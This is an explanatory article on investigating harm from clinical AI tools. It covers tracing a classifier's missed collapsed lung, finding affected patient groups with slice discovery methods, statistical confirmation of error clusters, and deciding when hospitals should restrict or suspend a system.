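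Reviewing only cases with bad outcomes leaves out most of a system's errors. If the doctor had recognized the collapsed lung herself, the patient would have been fine and the department would probably never have discussed the classifier's mistake. Vincent and colleagues recommend reviewing near misses too, partly because staff find them easier to talk about. For AI systems, near misses also show what kinds of error the model makes before one of them causes serious harm.

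### Wrong output and harm in Kenya

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose following a problem through five stages. A weakness in the data or design leads to a wrong or unsuitable output. Staff then accept, question or ignore it. Their response may change the patient's care, and that change may cause harm. In the fictional case, the classifier's developers had few X-rays with rods, the score was too low, the doctor relied on the green message, treatment came late and the patient went to intensive care. Anyone involved could have interrupted the sequence. A correct output can also lead to harm, for instance if a hospital has too few specialists to see everyone the system flags.

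The two Kenyan studies mentioned earlier show why separating these stages matters. In the first, the language model's harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 visits (58%) where reviewers found it. This suggests that clinicians accepted the advice, but doesn't prove that patients received the treatment or were injured by it.

The later trial, with 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in treatment failure, and the researchers reported no serious adverse events that they judged related to the model. A hospital might have switched the model off if it had looked only at the first study's 7.8% rate of harmful advice, or seen no reason to investigate individual errors if it had looked only at the trial.

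The trial also can't rule out a small amount of harm. Suppose treatment fails in 4% of patients and half of the 9,691 had care with the model. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 0.8 percentage points, and probably more because the trial randomized groups instead of individuals. Suppose also that harmful advice reaches the notes in 4.6% of visits, as in the first study, and causes treatment to fail in one in 20 of those visits. This would add only 0.23 percentage points to the failure rate, far too little for the trial to detect. Good advice to other patients could also offset this increase in the average failure rate. Reviewing individual cases is one of the few ways to find such errors, though it can't show whether the model does more harm than good overall.

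### A new procedure or better logs?

Researchers disagree about how much of this hospitals need to build specially for AI. Macrae argues that investigators have to examine the whole clinical system around an AI tool and combine clinical, technical, organizational and regulatory evidence. In *After harm involving AI*, a response to Macrae's essay, Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026) agree, but they think the revised London Protocol can be adapted to do this. In their view, AI may require new duties to record, keep and share evidence, but not a separate response to harm.

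Their main argument is that investigators never have full access to a doctor's thinking either. They reconstruct decisions from notes, interviews and other evidence, and can investigate an AI system the same way without examining every internal calculation. Liu and colleagues take a similar view of the model's code, which vendors rarely share. They think auditors can get most of the benefit without it, by running new cases through the system and looking at its outputs.

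Advocates of AI-specific procedures want more than logs. Balendran and colleagues propose case reports designed for AI systems, databases of known failures and routine tests to reproduce each error. They worry that hospitals without a way to find the cause of an error will simply disable the faulty system, which could disrupt care that depends on it. Liu and colleagues want vendors and hospitals to share responsibility for regular audits, including before any incident occurs.

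Johnston and colleagues make a strong case for a single investigation. With two, the AI inquiry could easily focus on the model and overlook the doctor's workload or the misleading message, while the clinical inquiry treated the score as a technical matter. But their letter is about reconstructing one patient's care, and a hospital can't tell from that evening's logs how the classifier performs on other people with spinal rods. To find out, it needs to run the model on saved cases, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues propose.

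A practical compromise is to add these tests to the ordinary investigation whenever an AI output may have contributed to harm. No one has shown that this would prevent more injuries than current practice, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin note little evidence that any AI governance process reduces harm to patients. Either approach depends on the vendor's cooperation, because the vendor often holds the logs and controls access to older versions of the model. Hospitals can more easily secure access to both in the purchase contract than after a patient has been injured.

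## Finding which patients are affected

The hospital in the fictional case has one confirmed error, a collapsed lung that its classifier scored too low in a woman with metal rods along her spine. Editing her X-ray suggested that the rods lowered the score. The hospital now has to find out whether the classifier also fails on other patients with rods, and which past patients got wrong results.

### Similar past cases and matched controls

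Staff can start with records that mention the suspected feature, such as operation codes for spinal surgery or radiology reports containing the word "rods". Many reports leave out old metalwork, so staff should search the images too. Similar inputs tend to have similar representations in a neural network's last hidden layer, so software can compare these representations to list the past X-rays that most resemble the woman's. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) used the same property to find groups of similar inputs on which a model performs poorly.

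Some models learn from images paired with text. Staff can use such a model to rank past X-rays by how well they match a typed description, such as "chest X-ray with metal spinal rods". In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ranked everyday photographs this way, then checked the best matches by eye. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built text and image searches into a tool for checking systems that locate objects in photographs.

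Suppose these searches find 480 X-rays with rods from the past three years. That count should exclude the woman's own X-ray, because it prompted the search and would inflate the error rate.

To count missed collapsed lungs, the team first has to establish which patients had one. It selects every X-ray where the report, or another scan within a day, raised the possibility of a collapsed lung. Two radiologists reread these X-rays without seeing the classifier's score or the original report, since a low score may have influenced whoever wrote that report. They reread X-rays with high scores as well as low ones, because reviewing only low scores would find misses but not show what share of collapsed lungs the classifier missed.

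The miss rate in patients with rods means little by itself, because the classifier also misses some collapsed lungs in patients without rods. The team therefore selects controls who have a collapsed lung but no rods, and matches them on age, X-ray machine, size of the collapse and whether they had a chest drain. Drains matter because the classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied did much worse on patients without them. The team should not match on how clearly the lung is visible, because the rods may cause errors by hiding it. The team must also identify collapsed lungs in the same way in both groups, or one group may contain a larger share of subtle cases.

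| | With rods | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 24 | 96 |
| Missed by the classifier | 12 | 12 |
| Miss rate | 50% | 12.5% |

The classifier missed collapsed lungs four times as often in patients with rods, but the rods might not be the cause. Many of these patients have curved spines, for example, which also change how the chest looks.

Staff can make the same comparison for other kinds of system. For a risk score, they search the saved inputs for a particular drug or laboratory. For a language model, they search the log for questions that mention the feature, and clinicians use the patient's record to decide on the right answer before reading the model's reply.

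### Changing one thing at a time

The team can test whether the rods themselves lower the scores by painting the rods out of all 24 X-rays, as in the earlier edit, and running the classifier again. Suppose nine of the 12 missed X-rays now score above the threshold, and one of the 12 that the classifier had caught drops below it. If the edit made no difference on average, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of nine or more going from missed to caught would be about 1%.

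The team also has to check that the painting itself isn't changing the results, so it paints out a strip of the same size over the shoulder. If this changes as many results as painting out the rods did, the rods are probably not the cause. The team can also add rods to X-rays on which the classifier found a collapsed lung and see whether the scores fall.

Painting a rod out of the image can't reveal the lung behind it, because the software fills the gap with made-up detail. If the rods cause errors by covering the edge of the lung, painting them out may therefore hardly change the classifier's score. A large change suggests instead that the classifier has learned something wrong about metal.

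A suspected scanner is harder to test because nobody should have an extra X-ray just to check a classifier. Staff can look for patients who had scans on both that scanner and another one within a few days. They can also reprocess the raw data from one machine with the other's software settings, which tests the processing but not the hardware.

Risk scores are easier because staff can restore a missing blood result or correct its units and recalculate the score. They should avoid creating impossible patients, for instance by raising creatinine sharply while leaving urea normal. With a language model, they can delete one detail from the question and run each version 20 times. If the model misses the diagnosis 14 times with the detail and four times without it, the detail probably affects its answer.

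### How Domino looks for unsuspected clusters

An incident draws attention to one feature, but the classifier may also fail on groups that nobody has thought to check. Slice discovery algorithms search for such groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used one.

Domino starts with three things for each patient i: the classifier's prediction ŷᵢ, the correct label yᵢ and an embedding zᵢ, which is a list of numbers representing the image. The embedding comes from a separate model trained on images and text together. Domino then assumes that every patient belongs to one of several hidden groups, S₁ to S_k, and looks for the groups that make the data most probable. It maximizes:

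log-likelihood = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of patients in group j. Domino models each group's embeddings as a normal distribution, so P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is high if the patient's image resembles the others in the group. The last two terms are high if the patient's label and prediction are common in the group. The algorithm estimates how likely each patient is to belong to each group, then recalculates each group's typical image, labels and predictions, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. In their experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted 25 groups and kept those where the predictions differed most from the labels.

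The weight γ sets how much errors count compared with appearance. Suppose the classifier misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray that could belong to either of two equally large groups, A and B. The image is four times as typical of A as of B. In A, half of the X-rays show a collapsed lung and half of the predictions are negative. In B, both shares are 90%, so the classifier misses most collapsed lungs. The probability of this label and prediction occurring together is 0.25 in A (0.5 × 0.5) and 0.81 in B (0.9 × 0.9).

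| γ | Chance that the X-ray belongs to group B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

A high γ makes Domino group errors together even if the images have less in common, while a low γ produces groups of similar images that may contain few errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. They advise lowering it if the groups make no sense to a person and raising it if the classifier does well on them. Real embeddings contain many more numbers than this example implies, so an image's embedding can make one group far more than four times as likely as another, and can still affect the grouping when γ is 10.

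Finally, Domino picks the phrase from a large collection that best matches each group. For chest X-rays, the phrases come from radiologists' reports.

Domino uses the classifier's outputs and doesn't need access to its internal workings, so a hospital can use it on a purchased system. The hospital must also have a correct diagnosis for every image. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 artificial settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each one, the model did worse on a particular group. Domino identified the group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For shortcuts planted in photographs, sorting the images into false positives, false negatives and correct answers worked better than Domino.

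Later methods have improved on this. One, described in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), links each image to its nearest neighbours and searches for a set of images with many errors and many links between them. On 886 of Domino's public test settings, 61% of the method's top ten images belonged to the right group when that group was rare in training, compared with 53% for Domino.

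Yu and colleagues also ran their method on a chest X-ray classifier in which they had not planted any failure. Among healthy patients, the method found a group on which the classifier was right 63% of the time, compared with 91% overall. The sampled images all showed the chest from the left side. The group may not include every side view, so the 63% does not estimate the classifier's accuracy on all side views.

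### Adding reports and scanner details

Hospitals have more than images to work with. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to use the radiologist's report and the technical details stored with each X-ray. They trained classifiers on public X-rays from Boston with one of three planted failures:

- In the training data for collapsed lungs, tubes and other devices were much more common in patients without the condition (a correlation of 0.7).
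- Side views made up only 2% of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart.
- In training a classifier to detect any abnormality, the researchers reversed the labels on 30% of abnormal frontal X-rays.

They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 300 test X-rays, and measured what share of the top ten X-rays in a discovered group had the planted feature. The baseline was the share of all the classifier's errors that had the feature, roughly what someone would get by picking errors at random.

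| Information used | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and technical details | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and technical details | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Technical details only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image, report and technical details | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Baseline | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The method did best on side views, but the technical details in the data already record the view. For devices, the gain over the baseline was modest. With wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations tested beat the baseline, and using all the information did worse than picking errors at random. Wrong labels had caused errors in both normal and abnormal X-rays, and the planted group was only a fifth of the test set, so other errors obscured it. Results improved when the researchers raised the group's share to 30%.

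These figures also somewhat overstate how well the algorithm would work in practice. It returned up to five groups, and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted failure. A hospital wouldn't know which group to trust. Bhatia is also a founder and director of the company Aival.

The software's explanations may be its most practical feature. To produce them, it compares the words in reports on misclassified X-rays with the words in reports on correctly classified X-rays of the same class. It picked out "tube" and "line" for the first failure and "lateral" for the second. For the third, it picked out "portable", which is an indirect clue because X-rays from portable machines are usually frontal. In the fictional hospital, it might pick out a word such as "rods" or "fusion".

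### Clustering by spatial frequency

Reports can't help if the cause is something nobody describes, such as how an image was sharpened. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* groups X-rays by their spatial frequencies rather than by anatomy. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high ones to fine edges and noise. The method measures the average strength of each frequency in an X-ray, then groups X-rays whose frequency profiles have a similar shape, whatever their overall strength. X-rays that fit no group of at least ten go into a single outlier group. The method needs labels only to measure the classifier's accuracy in each group.

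The researchers trained classifiers for three lung findings on X-rays from one collection and tested them on three others, for nine tests in total. In seven tests, the outlier group had a lower AUROC than the full test set. The largest gap was 0.209, with an AUROC of 0.530 for the outlier group, close to guessing, and 0.739 for the full set. In the other two tests, both on a Spanish collection, the outlier group's AUROC was higher by 0.043 and 0.036. The paper's average difference of 0.103 counts these two gains as losses, and counting them as gains reduces the average drop to about 0.086.

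An unusual frequency profile is therefore a reason to check whether the classifier fails on a group, but not proof that it does. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and some of the groups may be small. The outliers needn't resemble each other, so it would be hard to tell a radiologist which patients to watch for. All three researchers work for AZmed, a vendor of AI for reading X-rays, and nobody independent appears to have repeated the tests.

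The method did find poor performance that grouping by age, sex or view missed. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH collection, AUROC ranged only from 0.824 to 0.863 across those groups, but it was 0.645 in the worst group defined by frequency.

### Why a convincing cluster may be false

As in monitoring, every extra group tested adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10% of patients of every kind, and an algorithm examines 200 separate groups of 20 patients. Each group has a 1.1% chance of containing six or more errors, at least three times the expected two, so about two groups will look like serious error clusters by chance. Algorithms such as Domino increase this risk because they use the errors themselves to define the groups.

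People can then see a pattern in a group of images that doesn't hold for new ones. Johnson and colleagues showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students, who described the kind of image on which they thought a model did badly. The researchers tested each description on new photographs and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on matching images. The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for groups made by the algorithm Domino, 49% for groups made by another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for groups of errors picked at random. Only the difference between Domino and the random groups was statistically significant.

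How well a description fitted a group did not predict whether it was correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images matched, only 60% of descriptions were correct, about the same as for all groups from the two algorithms. This is probably because an algorithm that searches for errors may select the misclassified photographs of, say, giraffes behind trees and leave out the correctly classified ones. The group then looks coherent even though the model classifies most such photographs correctly. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, but the study didn't test them.

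Like an OOD detector, a search can miss a real problem if the network behind it has learned to ignore the feature causing the errors, such as sharpening or scanner noise. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the classifier's own representation was a poor choice for such a search. On photographs, it was nearly 15 points worse than embeddings from other models at placing the right images in the top ten. On chest X-rays, it was competitive when the errors came from a shortcut, presumably because a classifier that relies on chest tubes has to represent them.

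Finding planted failures is weak evidence that a tool can find rarer, subtler ones. In some of the Domino tests, the simulated model had a sensitivity of 40% inside the planted group and 75% or 80% outside it. In the multimodal study, the planted group made up 60 of the 300 test X-rays. If fewer than 1% of a hospital's X-rays show rods, 300 would include two or three. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security, because a search that finds nothing may have missed the cluster.

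### Confirming a cluster on fresh cases

A hospital can guard against false clusters by testing each one on cases that were not used to find it. Before looking at these cases, the team writes down the group's definition, the error it will count, how it will choose controls and the smallest difference that would matter. Staff must be able to apply the definition without seeing the classifier's output, so it could be "metal rods visible beside the spine" but not "group 7 from Domino".

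A reasonable rule is to confirm the cluster if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates lies above the margin chosen in advance. Suppose the team chooses 10 percentage points. Hospitals using the same version supply 30 new cases of collapsed lung with rods, of which the classifier missed 13 (43%), and 120 controls, of which it missed 15 (12.5%). For an error rate p measured in n patients, the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula in small samples, is:

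limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 27% to 61% with rods and 8% to 20% without. The lower limit for the difference combines the two:

(0.433 − 0.125) − √[(0.433 − 0.274)² + (0.196 − 0.125)²] ≈ 0.13

The upper limit, calculated the same way, is 0.49. The classifier's miss rate for collapsed lungs is therefore between 13 and 49 percentage points higher in patients with rods, and the team confirms the cluster.

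If there were only six new cases and the classifier missed three, the miss rate would be higher, at 50%, but its confidence interval would run from 19% to 81%. The lower limit for the difference would be about 5 percentage points, too low to confirm the cluster. The result also wouldn't show that the classifier is reliable on X-rays with rods, so the hospital can keep sending them straight to a radiologist while it collects more cases.

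The team needs a stricter standard when it tests several candidate clusters. With five candidates, it could use 99% intervals, which keep the overall chance of a false confirmation at about 5% or less. The lower limit for the rods would then be about 9 points, just below the margin. If error rates differ between the hospitals that supplied the cases, the team should also widen the interval to account for the design effect.

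New cases may take years to collect. If one in 20 X-rays with rods shows a collapsed lung, finding 30 cases requires about 600 such X-rays, more than the fictional hospital took in three years. The hospital could instead set aside half of its past cases before the search begins, but it would then have fewer cases to search for the cluster.

### The look-back

The hospital also has to decide which past patients to re-examine. It shouldn't always wait for confirmation, because a patient with a missed diagnosis may still need treatment and rereading old X-rays takes fairly little work.

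The review covers everyone with the feature who had an unreliable result while a faulty version was in use. In the fictional case, the previous version gave the woman's X-ray almost the same low score, so the review has to go back further than the latest update. Suppose that, of the 480 X-rays with rods, the classifier gave low scores to the 12 with missed collapsed lungs and to 410 with no recorded collapse. A radiologist eventually read all of them, so the 12 patients were diagnosed late, and staff need to check their records for harm from the delay. The other 410 X-rays need rereading in case the radiologist missed something too. At five minutes each, this would take about 34 hours.

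People should reread the X-rays. A newer version of the classifier could help decide which ones to read first, but it may share the old version's errors, so staff shouldn't skip any patient because of a low score.

How far back to search depends on the disease. A collapsed lung usually heals or causes obvious trouble within weeks, so the hospital reviews the most recent patients first, and rereading a three-year-old X-ray will rarely change anyone's treatment. If the classifier had missed possible lung cancers instead, older X-rays could matter much more, because some of those patients might have a tumour that is still treatable.

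The hospital should also estimate how many patients its search missed. Suppose 60,000 X-rays did not match the search, and staff check a random 300 of them and see no rods. At 95% confidence, the share with rods could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Here that is 1%, or 600 X-rays, which is more than the search found. If staff checked 3,000 and saw no rods, the limit would fall to about 60 X-rays.

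Hospitals should first contact patients who need another scan or treatment, by phone or in person, without waiting for the rest of the review. Patients whose diagnosis came late should also hear what happened and any known effects of the delay, even if they recovered. The law on what hospitals must disclose varies between countries.

It is less clear what to tell patients whose X-rays are normal on rereading. A letter about an AI error could worry hundreds of people who need no care. But some would want to know, and patients who learned of the review from a newspaper might reasonably feel that the hospital had hidden it. The hospital could contact only the patients with a wrong or uncertain result, and publish a notice about the review with a number others can call to ask whether their X-ray was reread.

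## Restricting or suspending a system, and returning it to use

While radiologists reread old X-rays, new patients with spinal rods keep arriving, and the hospital has to decide what to do with the classifier. Its options, from mildest to strongest, are to warn users, exclude a group of patients, change the threshold, go back to an earlier version, run the classifier in silent mode, or suspend it for everyone. The milder measures keep more of the system's benefit, but each works only under certain conditions.

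### Warning users or excluding a group

Staff can issue a warning quickly, without changing the software. It works only if clinicians can recognize the affected patients, see the warning while they are looking at the result, and have another way to reach a decision. Even then, people may make more errors than they would without the system, as they did in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments. A warning is therefore best for errors that do little harm, or for the first few hours while staff arrange something safer.

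Exclusion means the hospital stops using the output for a defined group and uses the fallback for those patients instead. Staff or software must recognize the group before anyone uses the output. That is easy for children, whose age is on record, and harder for patients with old metal implants that nobody recorded. If staff recognize only 80% of the 200 implant patients in the earlier example, the other 40 will still get results that are wrong half the time.

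Excluded patients also need another route to care. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a hypothetical emergency department that used an AI tool to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool was not approved for children, and it did not prioritize the scan of a child with bleeding inside the skull. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality but assumed the tool would flag it, so the report came several hours late. The department kept the tool for adults and began moving every child's head CT to the top of the list.

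### Changing the threshold or the version

A new threshold can help when the system still ranks patients correctly but its scores have shifted up or down, though staff need recent cases with known diagnoses to choose one. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems*, tested a breast-screening algorithm on past mammograms. At the threshold set in advance, it would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. Adjusting the threshold reduced the algorithm's rate to 13.0%. An upgrade to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled the algorithm's recall rate, so each software version needed its own threshold. With these thresholds, the algorithm would have recalled 91.4% of the cancers found at screening and 34.1% of those that appeared between screening rounds.

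In its account of this case, the Royal College of Radiologists concludes that the adjustment brought the recall rate into line with clinical expectations. But the adjusted rate of 13.0% is still more than twice the service's own rate, and a clinic would have to find staff for the extra tests.

No threshold can help if the system ranks patients wrongly. In the fictional case, the hospital could lower the threshold only for patients with rods, but it would first have to identify them, and could then exclude them instead.

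Going back to an earlier version works only if an update introduced the fault. The previous version of the fictional classifier scored the woman's X-ray almost as low, so reinstalling it would not have helped. The vendor must also still supply the old version, and it must work with the hospital's current scanners and records. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that a routine update to record software can change the definitions of the data a model uses. An older model would receive the same altered data, so staff have to correct the link between the records and the model instead.

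Versions of the same tool can differ a great deal. The Royal College describes a hospital that ran the old and updated versions of a tool for measuring lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, on the same scans. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. This doesn't show which version was right, so radiologists would need to measure a sample themselves. Doctors also judge nodules partly by their growth. If one version measured last year's scan and another measures this year's, a nodule may seem to grow only because the software changed, so staff should measure both scans with the same version.

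### Silent mode and full suspension

Silent mode is the same as a suspension for patients, and it needs the same fallback. If someone compares the scores with the eventual diagnoses, the hospital gains evidence about the system that doesn't depend on how staff respond to it.

Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a commercial algorithm that ran as a "silent reader" in UK breast screening. Experts at one of the 14 sites concluded that it was not accurate enough for the national programme. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* covers the same evaluation at Derby and Burton, and reports that the algorithm recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than the human readers did. Running the algorithm silently let the unit find this out without relying on its results.

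Staff have to switch the software off completely if merely running it does damage, for example because it writes wrong values into patients' records. Otherwise, the hospital usually learns more by running it in silent mode. Either way, staff must close every route by which the output reaches care. A sepsis score may appear in an alert, on a ward list and on a nurse's handover sheet, and turning off the alert leaves the other two.

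### Comparing the system with the fallback

The hospital can choose between these measures by estimating, for each group of patients:

benefit of restricting = N × (harm per patient with the system − harm per patient with the fallback) − cost of switching

N is the number of patients in the group the hospital expects to see before the system is fixed. If the result is positive, the hospital should restrict the system for that group. The downsides of switching include staff time, delays for other patients and mistakes made while people get used to a new routine.

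In the earlier implant example, the classifier is wrong about half of the 200 implant patients each year and 4% of the other 9,800. Suppose that the fallback is a radiologist who is wrong about 4% of implant patients. Counting every error as equally harmful, the options for one year are:

| Option | Errors, implant patients | Errors, other patients | Total errors | Scans moved to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
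| Keep the classifier for everyone | 100 | 392 | 492 | 0 |
| Exclude implant patients | 8 | 392 | 400 | 200 |
| Suspend for everyone, if the fallback errs on 4% of the others | 8 | 392 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Suspend for everyone, if the fallback errs on 6% of the others | 8 | 588 | 596 | 10,000 |

Excluding implant patients avoids 92 errors a year and keeps the classifier in use for the other 98% of patients. At five minutes a scan, exclusion takes about 17 hours of a radiologist's time a year, compared with about 830 hours for full suspension. Full suspension prevents no further errors, and it causes more errors than it prevents if the fallback's error rate for the other patients is even 1 percentage point higher than the classifier's. If the vendor can fix the problem in three months, exclusion avoids about 23 errors in that time.

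Errors differ in severity, so a fallback that makes more errors than the system can still do less harm. Suppose an unnecessary scan does one unit of harm and a missed diagnosis does ten. A system whose only errors are 10 missed diagnoses does 100 units of harm. A fallback that misses 3 diagnoses and orders 25 unnecessary scans makes 28 errors but does 55 units of harm.

The estimates don't need to be precise if the decision is the same across the plausible range. The fictional hospital sees about 160 X-rays with spinal rods a year, and about eight of them show a collapsed lung. Based on the new cases from other hospitals, the classifier's miss rate for these patients is between 27% and 61%, so it would miss between two and five collapsed lungs a year. Sending every X-ray with rods straight to a radiologist adds about three X-rays a week to the front of the queue, and that seems worth doing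 even if the classifier would miss only two a year.

### Suspending before the cause is known

Sometimes a hospital can't yet estimate the harm for each group because it doesn't know which patients are affected. Suppose staff find several serious errors the day after an update. They think there is a 20% chance that the update has raised the classifier's error rate from 4% to 20% for everyone. Finding out will take a week, during which about 200 patients will arrive. The fallback is wrong for about 5% of patients.

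expected errors if the classifier stays on: 200 × (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 14.4

expected errors if the hospital suspends it: 200 × 0.05 = 10

The hospital should suspend the classifier even though the update is probably harmless. On these figures, suspending it is better whenever the chance of a general fault is above about 6%.

Immediate full suspension is right when the possible harm is serious, staff can't tell which patients are at risk, and the fallback is nearly as good as the system normally is. It is also right if results are reaching the wrong patients' records, because staff then can't use the system's past accuracy to judge the results on the screen. The case for suspension is much weaker if the fallback is poor. A clinic with no radiologist might do better to keep using a doubtful classifier and ask a distant hospital to check its results.

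### Michigan's sepsis alert

The best-documented suspension took place at the University of Michigan in April 2020. The hospital used Epic's original sepsis model, described earlier, and alerted staff when a patient's score reached 6. It stopped the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, said the nurses had found the increase in alerts "untenable" (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

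Finlayson and colleagues, who include Singh, attribute the false alerts to distribution shift. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it often meant COVID-19. The committee decided to stop using the model.

Later research confirmed that alerts had increased, but not that they had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day:

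| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. The cancellations alone could have raised the share of patients with an alert to at most 14% (the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients), and only if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered one. The further rise to 21% must have come from patients who were newly admitted or had become sicker, or from false alerts. Two weeks later, alerts had reached 1,504 a day.

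Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so many of the new alerts may have identified people who were dangerously ill. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave died or needed intensive care. But the hospitals had designed their response to the alert for bacterial sepsis, and that response might not suit someone with COVID-19. Nurses also had limited time to respond.

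The decision looks reasonable under either explanation. Excluding COVID-19 patients would have required quick, reliable test results, which many hospitals lacked that spring. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but a fever still wouldn't have meant what it did before the pandemic. The hospital also gave up relatively little, since the model had missed two-thirds of Michigan's sepsis cases even before the pandemic. It is unclear from the three accounts whether Michigan turned the original alerts back on before switching to Epic's revised model.

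### Withdrawals since 2024

In recent public accounts, hospitals mostly dropped AI tools for reasons other than wrong output. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that US health systems gave up tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own software made redundant. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* gives similar reasons for 2025. An NHS trust abandoned a planned trial of "ambient voice" software before it reached patients because of concerns about its accreditation, according to HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off*. Manufacturers' recalls are a separate process from a hospital's own decision to suspend a tool. One study cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin found that 43 of 903 FDA-authorized AI devices had been recalled.

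In 2025, a hospital in southwest London ran out of funding for an AI tool that prioritized chest X-rays and withdrew it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Ethical AI in radiology* (2026) reports the case as London radiologist Susan Shelmerdine described it at a European radiology congress. While the tool was in use, the share of patients who had a follow-up CT scan within the national target time rose from about 20% to nearly 50%, and the average wait between an abnormal X-ray and the CT fell from about six days to three and a half.

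Some trainee radiologists found that they could no longer report X-rays confidently without the tool. Radiographers were relieved to lose it, because it had left them to explain suspicious findings to patients and arrange urgent scans. The before-and-after figures can't prove that the tool caused the shorter waits, but the case shows that withdrawing a tool that has been working well can cause problems.

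### Who can switch a system off

Marcus Schabacker, head of the US safety nonprofit ECRI, wants hospitals to settle who has authority over an AI device before they introduce it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. The article recommends that a protocol name who makes each decision and that hospitals test the protocol in drills.

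The fictional hospital might let any doctor disregard the classifier for one patient. The senior radiologist on duty could suspend it at any time for up to 72 hours, after which an AI committee would have to extend or end the suspension. One person should be able to stop the system, because a needless suspension for one night usually does little harm. Restarting it should require more than one person, so that the manager who championed the purchase can't decide alone. If the system runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital also needs its own way to block the output.

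Frontline staff will often notice trouble first, as the nurses did in Michigan. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for staff to report concerns and telling them what the committee did in response. Staff who never hear back may not report the next problem.

Written triggers make it harder to put off an uncomfortable decision to restrict or suspend a system. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, recommends specifying in advance which results would lead to retraining or suspension. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose matching the response to the problem. For example, staff might restrict a model or return to an earlier version if its accuracy falls, while a tool that sends specialists too many patients might need a different threshold or more staff. They give no universal limits and note that nobody has tested their scheme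 prospectively.

A trigger also has to allow for sample size. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, the rate at which radiologists disagree with the AI about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which prompts a targeted review and closer monitoring. If each audit covered 100 cases, disagreements would rise from 3 to 8, which chance could plausibly explain. If each covered 500, they would rise from 15 to 40, and chance would be a poor explanation.

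### Fallbacks, lost skill and the case against switching off

The decision rule should use the fallback's error rate with current staff, which may be higher than it was before the hospital adopted the system. The hospital may since have cut evening radiology shifts or stopped teaching nurses to score vital signs by hand. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* warns that an AI project can change processes and staffing in ways that are hard to reverse, so a project nobody maintains may leave patients worse off than if it had never started.

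Staff may also have lost skill. Finlayson and colleagues cite research in which overreliance on a computer aid for mammography made radiologists miss more disease. Radiographers in the UK survey *R-AI-diographers* worried about becoming dependent on AI, but this doesn't show that their skill had declined. The London trainees' loss of confidence is more relevant, but confidence doesn't measure accuracy either.

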